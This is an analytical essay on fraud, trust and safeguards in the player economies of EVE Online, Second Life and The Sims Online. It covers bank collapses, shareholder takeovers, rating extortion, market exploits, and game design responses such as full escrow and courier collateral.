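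LaVista Vista, a director whom Engadget had earlier described as the bank's auditor, discussed the theft in Engadget's *New perspective on EVE Online's latest bank embezzlement* (2009). Colleagues had become suspicious when Ricdic tried to access locked blueprints and odd transactions appeared in his wallet records. He was already planning to hand over the character that received customers' deposits, and perhaps to leave EVE. A trader who is about to leave has little future income to lose, so the previous section's condition for honesty was unlikely to hold.

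LaVista Vista believed that dividing the reserves had kept the loss small. But he acknowledged that Ricdic could have taken all the collateral the bank held, or waited for customers to send his character more deposits. Dividing the reserves therefore protected only some of the assets the chief executive could take.

Worried depositors withdrew about 600 billion ISK, three times what Ricdic had stolen, and supporters deposited 105 billion to help the bank pay them. LaVista Vista told Engadget in early July that the bank had "always been extremely sound". Less than eight weeks later, the bank stopped all withdrawals and interest payments.

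*EBANK Releases Financial Statements Revealing Depth of Crisis* (Svarthol, 2009), a report for EVE's official news, put the bank's assets at 884 billion ISK and its debts at more than 1.9 trillion. The board put the deficit at 1.2 trillion, roughly $30,000 at the rate Ricdic got for his ISK, and now estimated his theft at 250 billion. A borrower had also defaulted on a 275 billion ISK loan that Ricdic arranged, and salaries had cost 75 billion.

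The five largest losses in the bank's statement total about 672 billion ISK, which leaves over 500 billion of the deficit unexplained. In a statement quoted by Engadget's *EVE Online player run bank 1.2 trillion ISK in the red* (2009), the board admitted that "controls were not enforced, auditing was never completed and reporting was almost non-existent".

Dividing the reserves limited how much one director could steal, but it did not prevent bad loans. Depositors could not see those loans and had little reason to ask about them while the bank was paying interest. Depositors who withdrew in June got their money back, but those who believed the directors' reassurances ended up with frozen accounts in a bank that had less than half of what it owed.

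The failure also led another bank, Eve Central Reserve, to postpone its launch by at least two weeks, and the bank said it would use the time to improve its security (Svarthol, 2009, *EBANK Crisis Prompts Eve Central Reserve To Delay Launch*).

### Gaining control through shares

An investment fund called Titans 4 U relied on votes to protect its assets. Titans are EVE's largest warships, and the owner of an original titan blueprint can make copies and sell them to shipbuilders. In July 2009 a player named Bad Bobby sought to raise 265 billion ISK for a set of these originals. He promised a 40.5% return over twelve months, as Svarthol (2009) reported in *Bad Bobby To Launch A 265 Billion ISK IPO*. He kept the laboratory's location and the researchers' names secret to reduce the risk of attack, but the secrecy also made it hard for investors to check on them.

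The fund locked its blueprints, and only a shareholders' vote could release them. Trustees could recover the blueprints as long as Bad Bobby held no more than half the shares, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *EVE Online Player Scams Investors for Over $45,000 Worth of ISK*. This arrangement worked for about a year.

Bad Bobby got round it by proposing that the fund create more shares for additional trustees. The existing trustees agreed, but he kept the new shares. If he had held 200 shares out of 500, for example, another 150 would have given him 350 out of 650, or 54%. In September 2010 he dismissed the directors, and a vote to unlock the blueprints followed a day later. One of the other four trustees could not log on to oppose it, according to The Mary Sue's *EVE Online Player Steals $45,000 In In-game Coup*. He took five original blueprints, 156 billion ISK in cash and some equipment. Engadget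 valued the total at 850 billion ISK, or $45,000.

Bad Bobby said after the theft that he had run the fund legitimately while meaning to "keep his options open" (Svarthol, 2010, *Theft at Titans 4 U*). Vaerah Vahrokha, a player who audited investment offerings, had faced strong opposition from people who thought her number-crunching was pointless, and she told the fund's investors to enjoy their losses. But an audit of the accounts before the theft would probably have found a real business with its blueprints in place. To detect the risk, an auditor would have had to ask who could issue new shares and who would hold them until the new trustees arrived.

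Forgotten voting rights can be just as dangerous. In 2023 the founder of Event Horizon Expeditionaries, a corporation with 299 members, still held 1,000 shares, although he had left the game in 2018. PC Gamer's *EVE Online player uses obscure rule to pull off the biggest heist* describes how he and a partner got a character admitted to the corporation, gave it some of the shares and called a vote for a new chief executive.

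EVE decides such votes by a majority of the votes cast, and nobody else voted in the 72 hours allowed. The new chief executive removed the other directors and emptied the corporation. The founder valued the stolen assets at 2.23 trillion ISK, or more than $22,300. CCP confirmed the theft but not its value. Players had publicly discussed such takeovers in 2014, so the corporation's leaders could have learned of the risk.

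### Insiders with too much access

Other thieves persuaded an organisation to give them access. In 2005 the Guiding Hand Social Club, a group of players who took contracts as mercenaries and spies, infiltrated a corporation called Ubiqua Seraph. Mein-MMO's *For the greatest betrayal in the history of MMORPGs* says this took ten months, while Engadget says a year. The infiltrators worked their way up to positions of control, which gave them access to the corporation's shared stores. Some then ambushed and killed the chief executive's character while others emptied the stores.

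PC Gamer's *The 5 greatest moments in EVE Online history* puts the haul at 30 billion ISK, and Engadget values it at $16,500. The dollar figure is very approximate. The same amount of ISK would have cost about $6,750 at the eBay rate that The Escapist's *Trust Me* gave at the end of 2005.

Making newcomers prove themselves deters a thief only if the prize isn't worth the work. One infiltrator, Non Erata, used five other accounts and spent six months befriending the directors of Vanguard Frontiers, training its new members and paying for its chat channels. He built the record of an exceptionally helpful member, and the corporation made him a director. He then stole assets worth 600 billion ISK, or $13,000, according to IBTimes UK's *EVE Online corporate thief steals $13,000 worth of assets in daring heist*.

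Knowing someone for years does not guarantee their honesty either. In November 2023 a leader known as Jay Amazingness robbed Goonswarm, one of EVE's most powerful alliances. Its head, Asher Elias, had known him for ten years and had made him a director when he returned to the game. TechRadar's *EVE Online has been rocked to the core* reported players' estimates that the losses came to several trillion ISK. The real figure is uncertain, and Mein-MMO's *Player betrays friends in the MMORPG EVE Online after 10 years* notes that Goonswarm had an interest in playing down the damage to avoid looking weak.

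Some of these thieves also had more access than their jobs required. In 2017 the chief diplomat of the Circle of Two alliance took more than a trillion ISK in assets and used his position to seize its space stations, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *'You will lose both hands'*. He could have negotiated with other alliances without the power to give away the stations.

PC Gamer's *Meet the biggest scammer in EVE Online* describes how the con man Scooter McCabe took over an alliance that wanted to change sides in a war. Posing as an inspector, he told its leader that he had to make sure the offer was not a trap and asked for unlimited access for one of his characters. Once he had it, he had the members gather their ships in one station, made himself chief executive, expelled everyone and demanded 30 billion ISK for the ships' return. Checking the alliance's intentions would have required,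 at most, permission to view its records. Narrower permissions reduce the possible loss even when a leader trusts the wrong person.

### How often players kept their word

These cases don't show how common fraud was. The press reported spectacular thefts, and Engadget notes that most smaller ones never made the news. Honest ventures got even less attention. In October 2005, for example, the Interstellar Starbase Syndicate sold 3,600 shares in a planned space station at 10 million ISK each. Its organisers could have stolen the 36 billion ISK, which was more than the Guiding Hand took. They built the station instead, and The Escapist reported that after two months it was paying dividends of about 4.3%, close to the 4.7% a month they had projected.

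Investors did not always bear all the losses when a venture failed. In an EVE forum thread titled *IPO offering*, a player wrote about the collapse of a fund that still owed 168 billion ISK. Because he had vouched for someone involved, he offered investors either half of their money immediately or the full amount later with interest. All but three had received compensation when he wrote. By vouching, he had in effect put his own money at risk, although nothing in the game forced him to pay.

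The closest thing to a fraud rate is one investor's recollection, in a forum thread with William Ormono (2017), that about 10% of share offerings were frauds six or seven years earlier. He had concluded that someone who invested the same amount in every offering would have made a small profit. If a tenth of offerings lose everything, the rest have to return about 11% on average for such an investor to break even. He also warned against investing more in larger offerings, which suggests that they did worse. He did not know whether the rate still held in 2017.

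Fraud appears to have been much rarer in at least one other game. Van Bezooijen studied a trading community in Guild Wars 2 that relied on reputation and social norms, without formal punishments, and found that fraud was "exceedingly rare" even between strangers.

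## Failed banks and failed ratings in Second Life and The Sims Online

Until January 2008, anyone could open a bank in Second Life, and a dishonest banker could cash out the deposits through official channels, which a banker in EVE could not do. Ginko Financial, the best known of these banks, failed in August 2007 owing about L$200 million, or roughly $740,000 at the usual rate of L$270 to the dollar.

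### Ginko Financial

Ginko collected deposits through cash machines in popular spots, which also handed advertisements to passing characters. One customer, a parks employee from near Chicago, told her story in MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007). She earned 37 cents an hour hosting a bingo-like game in Second Life and kept her savings in Ginko until she wanted to buy something. Her balance reached L$39,000 ($144), about 390 hours' basic pay.

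Interest compounded daily. At one stage Ginko paid 0.145% a day, at which a deposit would grow by about 70% in a year (1.00145³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.70). By July 2007 ordinary deposits earned 0.10% a day, or 44% a year. But Ginko was also offering 0.20% a day on 30-day notes, or 107% a year, its highest rate ever, as the lawyer and blogger Benjamin Duranske noted in *Ginko Wrapup* (2007).

Ginko's operator went by Nicholas Portocarrero and did not disclose his investments. When an interviewer asked in October 2006 whether Ginko earned its returns by lending, he replied that it was lending the money to itself, although its website described loans to trustworthy borrowers. Duranske later heard that Portocarrero was a Brazilian named Andre, then added a note that this was in dispute.

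Residents had been suspicious for years. In the November 2005 forum thread *Ginko Financial doing exactly what they said they'd do*, Murakami (2005) addressed people who didn't care whether Ginko was a Ponzi scheme because they had joined early, warning them that a bankruptcy court could make them return their profits. Deposits still grew from about L$114 million in February 2007 to L$193 million at the end of July. Interest at 0.10% a day would explain only about a quarter of the increase, so people were still depositing new money.

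In July, Linden Lab banned gambling to comply with American law. According to MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007), the ban wiped out about 5% of the virtual economy. Ginko had invested heavily in gambling businesses, and MediaVillage's *Second Life Bank Collapse* suggested that casinos withdrawing their own deposits may have started the run.

Ginko cut the daily withdrawal limit from about $1,100 to $19 (L$5,000). Another resident found a customer trying desperately to withdraw L$400,000, which would have taken 80 days at that rate. Virtually Blind (2007), Duranske's blog, reported that Portocarrero tried to borrow against the bank's assets. He then proposed that Ginko buy AVIX, one of Second Life's stock exchanges, with money from a share sale on AVIX itself. The plan quickly fell apart when residents questioned it at a public meeting.

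Portocarrero admitted to Duranske that Ginko had no liquid funds. He had put some of the deposits into Second Life investments that he could not sell for what he had paid, and some into websites he hoped would become valuable.

Duranske was also tracking the deposit total on Ginko's website. On 31 July the total fell by L$3.1 million in four hours, nearly all of it in what looked like a single transaction. That was as much as 600 ordinary customers could withdraw in a day. Another resident passed on Portocarrero's explanation that the transaction was a trade with a representative of AVIX. For hours afterwards customers could withdraw only tiny sums, which came from deposits by the few people who had not heard the news.

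Ginko converted the deposits into "perpetual bonds", which soon lost most of their value and ceased to exist in October. MIT Technology Review quoted Duranske's estimate that losses may have reached $700,000, while Live Science's *Bank Run* gave $750,000. Both figures are close to customers' total balances. Those balances included interest that Ginko had credited but probably never earned, so customers had deposited less than the total.

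### Why outsiders could not tell what Ginko was

A Ponzi scheme and a badly run bank can look the same to a depositor. Either can pay interest out of new deposits for years and collapse when too many people withdraw at once. They differ in whether the operator was trying to earn the interest, but outsiders could see neither his investments nor his intentions.

The available evidence fitted both an honest bank and a fraud. Ginko's yield had fallen by 60% in the 16 months to February 2007, according to Virtually Blind's *Law Journal Says Ginko Financial Probable Ponzi* (2007). An honest bank might cut its rate because its investments were earning less, and a fraudster might do so to make the money last longer. Portocarrero stayed to answer hostile questions, which a thief had little reason to do, and Gwyneth Llewelyn (2008), in *No More Banking!*, thought Ginko was very likely not a fraud.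 But Portocarrero had been paying himself and his staff out of deposits, and Duranske estimated these payments at $87,000 over 29 months.

Seeing the accounts might not have shown whether Ginko was solvent. The bank was reportedly the largest shareholder in the parent company of another exchange, the World Stock Exchange, and selling a large number of those shares would have sharply lowered their price. If an accountant had valued them at the latest price, the bank could have looked solvent until it tried to sell them.

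Depositors could have judged the risk without knowing the operator's motives. Paying 44% on $700,000 takes about $308,000 a year, before any salaries. A finance professional commenting on Duranske's article said that a money manager who makes about 20% is considered good. Ginko was therefore likely to fail even if Portocarrero was honest.

Another commenter pointed out that he could open a new bank a month later and nobody would know it was the same person. He wanted Linden Lab to verify that each resident had only one identity.

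### Linden Lab's banking rule

On 8 January 2008 Linden Lab ended its policy of leaving such matters to residents. From 22 January, nobody could use a cash machine or other object in Second Life to offer interest, or any direct return on an investment, without proof of a government registration or a financial institution's charter. In its announcement, reproduced in Creative Shed's *Virtual banking* (2008), the company said that several other banks had defaulted since Ginko's collapse and that banks were promising as much as 60% a year. Linden Lab would remove the machines and might close the accounts or take the land of bankers who carried on. It asked banks to honour withdrawals in the meantime.

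Linden Lab knew of no chartered bank doing business in Second Life, so in practice the rule was a ban. Finextra's *Second Life cracks down on unregulated banks* reported that customers rushed to withdraw money from JT Financial, Midas Bank and BCX Bank. Llewelyn reported that most banks, or at least the most fraudulent ones, had already shut down their cash machines. A commenter on her article said that BCX had been offering 130% a year.

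The two weeks' notice gave every bank a known end date, which weakened bankers' reasons to repay and encouraged depositors to withdraw their money before others did. The deadline was also hard on honest bankers, because a bank that has lent out its deposits usually can't call in all its loans in two weeks.

Linden Lab defended the ban by saying that it could not predict which banks would fail and could not act as a banking regulator. Princeton CITP's *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators* added that the company had no process for licensing or investigating banks, and no power to jail anyone. Duranske's only complaint about the ban was that it had taken too long. Residents had set up watchdogs, including the Second Life Exchange Commission, which set standards for financial disclosure, and a bureau that rated businesses and handled complaints. But David Naylor, a lawyer whose firm had an office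 in Second Life, told MIT Technology Review that watchdogs could warn people about malpractice but could not compensate them.

Critics objected that a small bank dealing in Linden dollars had almost no chance of getting a charter, so the rule shut out honest bankers along with frauds. One resident, Prokofy Neva, asked where businesses would now find money to grow. Robert Bloomfield, an accounting professor at Cornell University who studied virtual economies, told Live Science that he was disappointed to lose a "fascinating experiment in libertarianism and self-regulation".

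Some residents suspected that Linden Lab wanted to protect its own sales of Linden dollars, because people who could not raise money from other residents would have to buy it on the LindeX. A commenter on Llewelyn's article replied that a company with that motive would have banned moneylending and rival currency exchanges, but the rule banned neither.

The ban removed the kind of business in which a thief could build up the most money before anyone asked for it back. Depositors are content to leave their money with a bank indefinitely, and the interest it credits gives them a reason to add more. A reader of the game designer Raph Koster's *Virtual banking* argued that the scams would move elsewhere. A seller of virtual T-shirts, for example, could deliver the first few orders, take many prepaid ones and then disappear. The reader is right that other businesses can run exit scams, but customers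 expect a T-shirt within weeks, so the seller has less time to collect money.

### The stock exchanges

Linden Lab's *Policy regarding inworld banks* covers stock offerings, but leaves open whether it covers Second Life's stock exchanges, where residents sold shares in their virtual businesses. Engadget's *Linden Lab cracks down on Second Life Banks* predicted that the World Stock Exchange would have to change because it paid interest on customers' cash. The exchange's head, Luke Connell, said in Creative Shed's *World Stock Exchange* that it was purely fictional. According to Engadget's *How legal are virtual banks and stock exchanges?* (2007), Australia's securities regulator had said that such exchanges were outside its jurisdiction, though consumer authorities might challenge their claim to be games.

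The stock exchange AVIX, which became SLCapex, did not pay interest and stayed open. Its owners gave researchers unusually good records of strangers raising money from one another without legal protection. *Unregulated Stock Markets in Second Life* (Bloomfield and Cho, 2011) covers its trading from May 2007 to December 2009. Businesses raised almost $145,000 in 32 initial share offerings, and none is known to have published audited accounts. The total value of shares on the exchange fell by about 80% after the gambling ban and the banking scandals, then recovered to a peak of about $1 million in February 2008, just after the banking rule took effect.

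Investors lost 71% overall. Bloomfield and Cho could calculate returns for 22 issuers, only one of which paid out more in dividends than it had raised. Issuers who raised more money produced worse returns, as reputation theory would predict if larger sums are more tempting to misuse. Issuers who kept a larger share of their own business did better. The offerings with the heaviest losses were also those in which small investors fared worst relative to the four largest investors in each business.

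The 71% may be too high, because Bloomfield and Cho counted shares as worthless once they left the exchange. For example, they recorded a 92% loss on the exchange's own shares because those stopped trading on 25 February 2009. But a new listing for the exchange opened that day with exactly one-tenth as many shares, so the old shareholders may have received new shares in return. Bloomfield and Cho also could not tell whether issuers had misused the money or run bad businesses.

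They were more puzzled that anyone had invested at all. Economic theory predicts that investors who expect to be cheated will refuse to buy or demand some protection, such as an independent check on the business, but these investors did neither. By the end of 2009, only five businesses were still actively trading, down from 24 at the peak, and the number of active traders had fallen from about 650 to about 100.

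### Ratings that residents swapped

Second Life also had a general rating system, in which residents paid a small fee in Linden dollars to rate one another. For a time, good ratings increased the weekly allowance that Linden Lab paid residents. Residents traded ratings, and the company later removed the system.

Charging for ratings doesn't stop residents from swapping fake ones if a rating is worth more than the fee. Suppose that giving a rating costs L$1 and receiving one is worth L$3. Two residents who have never done business can praise each other and each gain L$2. A fee above L$3 would make the swap unprofitable, but it would also discourage honest raters, who pay the same fee and get nothing in return for recommending a good seller.

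Ratings cost little to give compared with what they were worth to the recipient, and a resident could rate someone without having bought anything from them. Requiring a purchase first would have made it more expensive to swap ratings, at least where the two sides could not fake the purchase as well. Readers would also have known what the rating was about, which matters because praise from a friend is weak evidence that a seller delivers.

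### Extortion in The Sims Online

The Sims Online was a game of suburban life that Maxis, part of the publisher Electronic Arts, released in December 2002. Players could declare others friends or enemies. Each player's profile showed their own face in the centre, surrounded by the faces of the people who had rated them. The faces of those who trusted the player had green outlines, and an untrustworthy face appeared in bright red.

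*Building Web Reputation Systems* (2010), by the online community designers Randy Farmer and Bryce Glass, describes how gangs abused these marks. Koster quoted the account in *Don't Display Negative Karma*. A gang member would demand all of a newcomer's simoleons, the game's currency, and give them five minutes to decide. Anyone who refused would get so many red marks that nobody would play with them or rent them a house. Three members had already marked the newcomer red to prove they were serious, and they promised to change the marks to green after payment.

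Reports from 2003 support much of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Online Games Can Stimulate Real-World Pain* describes gangs gathering members to give a target several "red links". Neowin's *Mobs Move Into Sims Online Power Vacuum* describes 28 gang members descending on a rival's property to do this. It also mentions gangs demanding 100,000 simoleons as protection money, but those gangs threatened to tear down the victim's house. The evidence that gangs used the threat of red links to demand money comes mainly from Farmer and Glass.

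Much of what outsiders learned about the gangs came from *The Alphaville Herald*, an online newspaper named after the game's first city. Peter Ludlow, a philosophy professor who interviewed players in character, founded it. *Digital Dystopia* (Steen, Davies and colleagues, 2006) lists negative reputation links, harassing messages and the abuse of roommates' powers among the gangs' tools. In one scheme, a gang sent someone to become the victim's roommate and then demolish the house. The best-known gang planned its activities on Yahoo's messaging service because Maxis logged in-game conversations.

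A rival group, the Sim Shadow Government, boasted 1,000 members and set out to punish players who harassed others. According to Reason magazine, one of its founders admitted using the same tactics as the mafias, though only against people who caused trouble. A player looking at someone's red marks could not tell whether they came from cheated customers, a gang or vigilantes.

Farmer and Glass wrote that victims typically decided the game wasn't worth $10 a month. A commenter on Koster's article thought the gangs' influence was exaggerated. He believed most players ignored the marks once they saw how easy it was to abuse them, and that players who collected friends to get a high score had done more to ruin the system. Subscriptions fell from a peak of about 105,000 in June 2003 to 57,500 by April 2004, but Steen and colleagues mostly blame dull gameplay, so the decline is weak evidence of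 how many people the gangs drove away.

The marks worked as a threat partly because anyone could give one to a stranger. They were also free, as a reader of Bruce Schneier's *Virtual Mafia in Online Worlds* (2009) pointed out. A fee would have had to be high to stop the gangs. If each red mark had cost 1,000 simoleons, 28 of them would have cost 28,000, still much less than a payment of 100,000. The gang would also have had to spend that only on victims who refused to pay.

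Gangs could also remove the marks they had given, and charge victims for doing so. Making marks permanent would have stopped this, although victims might still have paid to avoid being marked. It would also have kept honest players from removing a mark they had given by mistake or in a quarrel.

Farmer and Glass advised against displaying negative ratings at all. That stops the gang from using them to hurt other players, but it also hides genuine complaints, so a cheat with a few friends' praise looks much like an honest beginner. Boing Boing (2009) noted that bad ratings are also weak because people who receive them tend to abandon their accounts. Players who had spent hours building a reputation had more to lose, and the Los Angeles Times reported that red marks could devastate them.

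In the discussion of Koster's article, the game designer Richard Bartle suggested showing each player only the opinions of people whose past ratings agreed with their own. A gang's red marks would then be visible mainly to players who rated others as the gang did. Another commenter objected that scammers usually target newcomers, who have not rated anyone yet, so the system would have no basis for choosing whose warnings to show them.

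## Market manipulation and trading safeguards in EVE Online

EVE's bank and investment frauds depended on promises that the game does not enforce. Everyday trade mostly works without promises, because CCP's software exchanges the goods and money simultaneously. But players can also exploit the software's rules. In 2012, five players reportedly made more ISK this way than EVE's largest Ponzi scheme had, without having to deceive any investors.

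### Rewards based on prices that players could set

Players in EVE can enlist in a permanent war between the game's computer-run empires. In 2012 an expansion called Inferno began giving them loyalty points for killing enemy players. They could spend the points in a special shop and sell what they bought for ISK. CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the number of points depended on the value of what they destroyed, which the game calculated from each item's average price in recent sales.

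The Goonswarm player Aryth described in *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (2012) how he and a few friends exploited this. They enlisted spare characters on opposing sides, filled one character's ship with goods and had an opposing character destroy it. The reward was one point for every 10,000 ISK of recorded value destroyed. CCP expected the points to be worth about a tenth of the victim's loss, so players who destroyed their own goods should have lost money.

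At first, a bug made blowing up cargo profitable. The game paid for cargo that survived the explosion as well as cargo that didn't, and the group collected the surviving goods and blew them up again. A datacore, an in-game item, cost them 25 points and 25,000 ISK in the shop but earned 63.5 points. CCP soon fixed the bug, and the fix halved the reward. After spending 25 points on a replacement datacore, the group would have had about seven points left, worth roughly 13,500 ISK at the price they were getting, which was less than the 25,000 ISK they also had to pay.

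The group then worked out that the game's recorded prices were averages over about three months of sales across EVE. In one test they chose an item that sold only five to ten times in 90 days and traded it among themselves at inflated prices until the average rose.

Suppose an item sells nine times for 100,000 ISK, and then once for 1 billion ISK between two characters with the same owner. The average price rises to about 100 million ISK, so destroying one of these items earns about 10,000 points instead of 10. The owner loses only the market fees, because the billion ISK moved between their own wallets.

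Once the game updated its averages, the group could produce points for 81 ISK each. They had earlier turned points into goods worth about 2,000 ISK per point. Aryth boasted that they sold so many of these goods that prices collapsed, which also reduced the earnings of players who had won points by fighting or completing missions.

Engadget reported that the five players made 5 trillion ISK, nearly five times what Phaser's founders kept. PC Gamer's *EVE players make over 175000 blowing up their own spaceships* valued this at more than $175,000. CCP told Prima Games that it had not verified the total.

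The players reported the scheme to CCP Games themselves after using it for about two weeks. CCP corrected some of the recorded prices by hand and changed how it calculated them. It seized the group's points and shop items and said it would return only the ISK they had put in. The players kept their accounts. The one who made the report got CCP's usual reward, although CCP told players to report such flaws before using them. CCP had let Phaser's founders keep what they took from other players, but it treated this scheme as an exploit because the group could create points almost without limit.

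The payout was flawed because it depended on a price that the people collecting it could set. Even a three-month average gives little protection against manipulation when there are few genuine sales to outweigh. Sellers of AI services who pay themselves to climb a ranking exploit the same flaw.

### The technetium cartel

Goonswarm also belonged to a technetium cartel that year. Manufacturers needed this material for all of EVE's more advanced "Tech 2" ships and equipment. Players extracted it from moons that were all in one region of the game, according to CCP Fozzie's *Tech is fine l2p*. EVE News 24's *Moments in History* (2018) reports that the cartel's alliances controlled 90% of the supply.

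Before technetium producers formed a cartel, small fleets often attacked their mining stations. The fleets could rarely destroy a station quickly, but they could stop it from mining for a while. In April 2012 one alliance tried to capture two moons from allies of Goonswarm. The rival powers then negotiated a truce and formed a cartel called the Organisation of Technetium Exporting Corporations, or OTEC. Members agreed to push up the price, leave one another's technetium moons alone and, to some extent, help defend them. On 8 May three members assembled more than 700 players to protect one member's moon from an outsider.

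No court could enforce this agreement either, but it suited its members because each owned valuable moons that the others could attack, and none could break the truce in secret. Some players thought the cartel hardly needed to restrict supply, because manufacturers kept buying about the same amount of technetium even as the price rose.

Goonswarm also increased demand for technetium by paying players to destroy mining ships, which contained the material and had to be replaced. According to EVE News 24, the campaign destroyed property worth about 2 trillion ISK in two months.

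CCP responded by letting manufacturers use cobalt and platinum to make platinum technite, an intermediate product that had required technetium. Each unit consumed five units of cobalt and half a unit of platinum, after the process returned 90% of the platinum put in. CCP expected players to ignore this recipe most of the time, but it limited how far the cartel could raise the price of technetium before manufacturers switched.

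CCP Fozzie (2013), in *Resource Shakeup in Odyssey*, said the substitute had significantly improved the market over nine months. That June, CCP also changed the recipes for Tech 2 goods to shift much of technetium's value to rarer minerals, and added deposits of some of these minerals to randomly chosen moons.

Two EVE News 24 articles differ on what broke OTEC, the technetium cartel. A 2018 history attributes the collapse to a growing dispute between two of the main members. *PL threatening to break OTEC* (2014) says the agreement worked very well until CCP changed which minerals the moons held, after which one member broke it by going to war. Both could be right, since members had less reason to keep the peace once technetium was worth less.

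The underlying problem was concentrated supply. Buyers paid more because the sellers had learned to trust one another. Ratings or escrow would not have helped, because buyers already knew who the sellers were and got what they paid for.

### Buy orders without enough money behind them

Traders in EVE can post a *buy order*, a standing offer to buy an item at a set price. The game normally held the full price in escrow, so a seller was sure to be paid. But a skill called Margin Trading let experienced characters put up as little as 24% of the price. The rest was supposed to come from the buyer's wallet when someone filled the order.

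Suppose a scammer has five rare items worth 10 million ISK each and lists them for sale at 100 million each. He uses another character to post an order to buy five of them for 140 million each, which can be filled only by selling all five at once. The order is worth 700 million ISK, but he puts only 168 million in escrow and empties the character's wallet.

A trader sees a chance to make 200 million ISK and buys all five items for 500 million. When she tries to sell them, the game cancels the buy order because the buyer's wallet is empty and can't cover the missing 532 million. She is left with items worth only 50 million, so she has lost 450 million.

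In CCP Games' *Latest Jita Scam Explained*, a player points out that traders could not see whether a buy order had enough money behind it. Reading the order carefully would therefore not have helped the trader. But a cautious trader might still have wondered why the buyer had not bought the cheaper items on sale nearby.

CCP Games' *Broker Relations* (2020) announced that every new buy order would need full escrow, and Imperium News confirmed that the rule took effect on 10 March 2020. Existing orders could run until filled or expired, which took at most 90 days, so the scam that relied on buy orders without full escrow was impossible by mid-June. Players had been publishing instructions for this scam since at least 2014.

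The fault was that buy orders looked binding but were not fully backed by money. Fixing it also tied up more of honest traders' money. They could previously use 1 billion ISK to support more than 4 billion ISK of buy orders, but now they need the full amount, even if sellers will probably fill only a few of the orders.

### Automatic exchange and contracts

With full escrow, the item and the money change hands at the same moment on the central market, so neither side has to go first. Buyers can still overpay, and the market does not deliver the item to them. PC Gamer's *EVE Online's biggest scammer tells us his secrets* describes how some players sell goods very cheaply in a star system where their friends wait to ambush whoever comes to collect them.

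Players use *contracts* for things the central market does not handle, such as bundles of goods or fully equipped ships. When a seller posts a contract, the game takes the items and the seller can no longer change the terms. EVE University says the main remaining risk is misreading those terms. A seller might add a zero to the price or leave out the most valuable item named in the description. A seller might also list the same item on both sides of the contract, so that the buyer pays for it and immediately hands it back.

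The con man Scooter McCabe told PC Gamer that such scams pay off "once in a blue moon" and that mining is a better use of a player's time. He prefers to talk victims into handing over money directly. This is one con man's opinion, but it suggests that contracts make fraud harder where players use and read them.

EVE also once had "freeform" contracts, whose terms the game did not enforce. CCP removed them in June 2009 because of what it called "griefing problems", as Engadget's *WTB scammer tears* (2009) reported. After that, the game had no contract type for loans or investments.

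*Emergent Economic Behaviors*, part of the white paper for EVE Frontier, a newer game set in the same fictional universe, promises to solve this with blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically. Such a program can hand over a borrower's deposit, but it cannot recover money the borrower has already spent or moved elsewhere.

### Collateral for couriers

A player who hires a stranger to move goods has to hand them over before they are delivered. EVE's courier contracts therefore require *collateral*, money the courier puts in escrow when accepting the job. If the package does not arrive in time, the customer gets the collateral.

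Suppose the goods are worth 1 billion ISK and the reward for delivery is 10 million. The table shows what each side gains, in millions of ISK, if the delivery fails. It assumes that a dishonest courier keeps the goods and that a dishonest customer loses them.

| Collateral | Courier's gain from stealing | Customer's gain from sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 390 | −390 |
| 1,100 | −110 | 110 |
| 2,000 | −1,010 | 1,010 |

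A courier who posts too little collateral can profit by stealing the goods, and a customer who demands too much can profit by destroying the courier's ship. EVE University advises customers to set collateral slightly above the value of the goods. The customer then gains a little if the delivery fails, but an ambush is rarely worthwhile because it takes time and usually means losing ships. Couriers should be suspicious of small loads with large collateral, especially on routes through dangerous space.

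A customer can also make delivery impossible. EVE News 24's *Incoming nerf to EVE scamming* (2018) describes contracts to deliver goods to a player-owned station where the courier has no permission to dock. When the delivery deadline passes, the scammer collects the collateral. CCP was then planning a change to stop this. According to a player in the forum thread *Private Station Scam Attempt*, CCP later also prevented players from creating courier contracts to stations that were not online.

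Some scammers still got around these fixes. In another thread, *Hanger Offline, Courier Contract Failures*, a courier reports losing 3.2 billion ISK on a delivery to a station whose contract service was offline. Another player replies that the scam is less of a problem than before, because a station is much more vulnerable to attack while that service is offline. The scam works because the game checks only whether the package arrived, and a customer who controls the destination can decide whether it does.

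The best figures on how well collateral works come from courier firms. Red Frog Freight, the best known, completed nearly 200,000 contracts a year, according to *Community Spotlight* (CCP Eterne, 2013). In a forum discussion of that article, the firm's founder, Locin WeEda (2013), posted results for six days in April 2013, which total 2,569 completed contracts and six failures, a failure rate of about 0.2%. The thread *Push Industries* (2013) gives similar rates for Red Frog and a competitor, if the figures given there as percentages are actually fractions, as the number of failures implies.

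These are the firms' own numbers, and they include late deliveries and ships lost to pirates, so theft was even rarer. The firms also screened their pilots and rejected badly written contracts, so it is hard to say how much of their success was due to collateral. But Red Frog told CCP that its service was only slightly safer than a public contract. Its first theft by a pilot, in June 2010, involved packages for which customers had required no collateral. The firm publicised the theft, and its business tripled soon afterwards.

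Collateral also exposes couriers to bad luck, since they lose it even when pirates unconnected to the customer destroy the ship. Red Frog's pilots paid 5% of their basic rewards into an insurance fund, which covered them if they had followed the firm's rules. One of its managers also advised couriers to protect themselves with a second identity, accepting contracts with one character and flying with another so that ambushers could not tell which ship to wait for.

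### Chribba and the trade in giant ships

For years, EVE's largest ships were too big to dock at any station, so players could not sell them through the market or by contract. The seller had to leave the ship in open space for the buyer to board, and one of them had to trust the other. Many hired a player called Chribba, who held the buyer's money until the buyer had the ship.

PC Gamer's *Meet the most honest man in EVE Online* reports that the player it profiles charged 300 million to 500 million ISK to handle each trade of a ship that cost about 20 billion to 100 billion ISK. By his own count, he had handled more than 52 trillion ISK and 3,000 of these ships by June 2012 (CCP Phantom, 2012, *Community Spotlight*).

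Clients trusted him with 50 or more times his fee, but stealing from one of them would have cost him more in future fees than he gained, as long as he expected a few more years of business. If he started in 2005, when CCP introduced the ships, he averaged about eight trades a week. At a fee of 400 million ISK per trade, he could earn the price of a 20 billion ISK ship in about six weeks and that of a 100 billion ISK ship in about seven months. Because each trade was short, he also held much less money at a time than a bank would, so he had less to gain from theft.

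Chribba had also run free websites for players since 2005, and he told PC Gamer that behaving badly did not appeal to him even in a game. When his business ended in 2016, he had no future fees to lose, so theory would predict a final theft. But PC Gamer found that he was still widely admired afterwards, which suggests that future fees were not his only reason for being honest. His case is weak evidence about brokers in general, since others trusted with escrow have stolen it.

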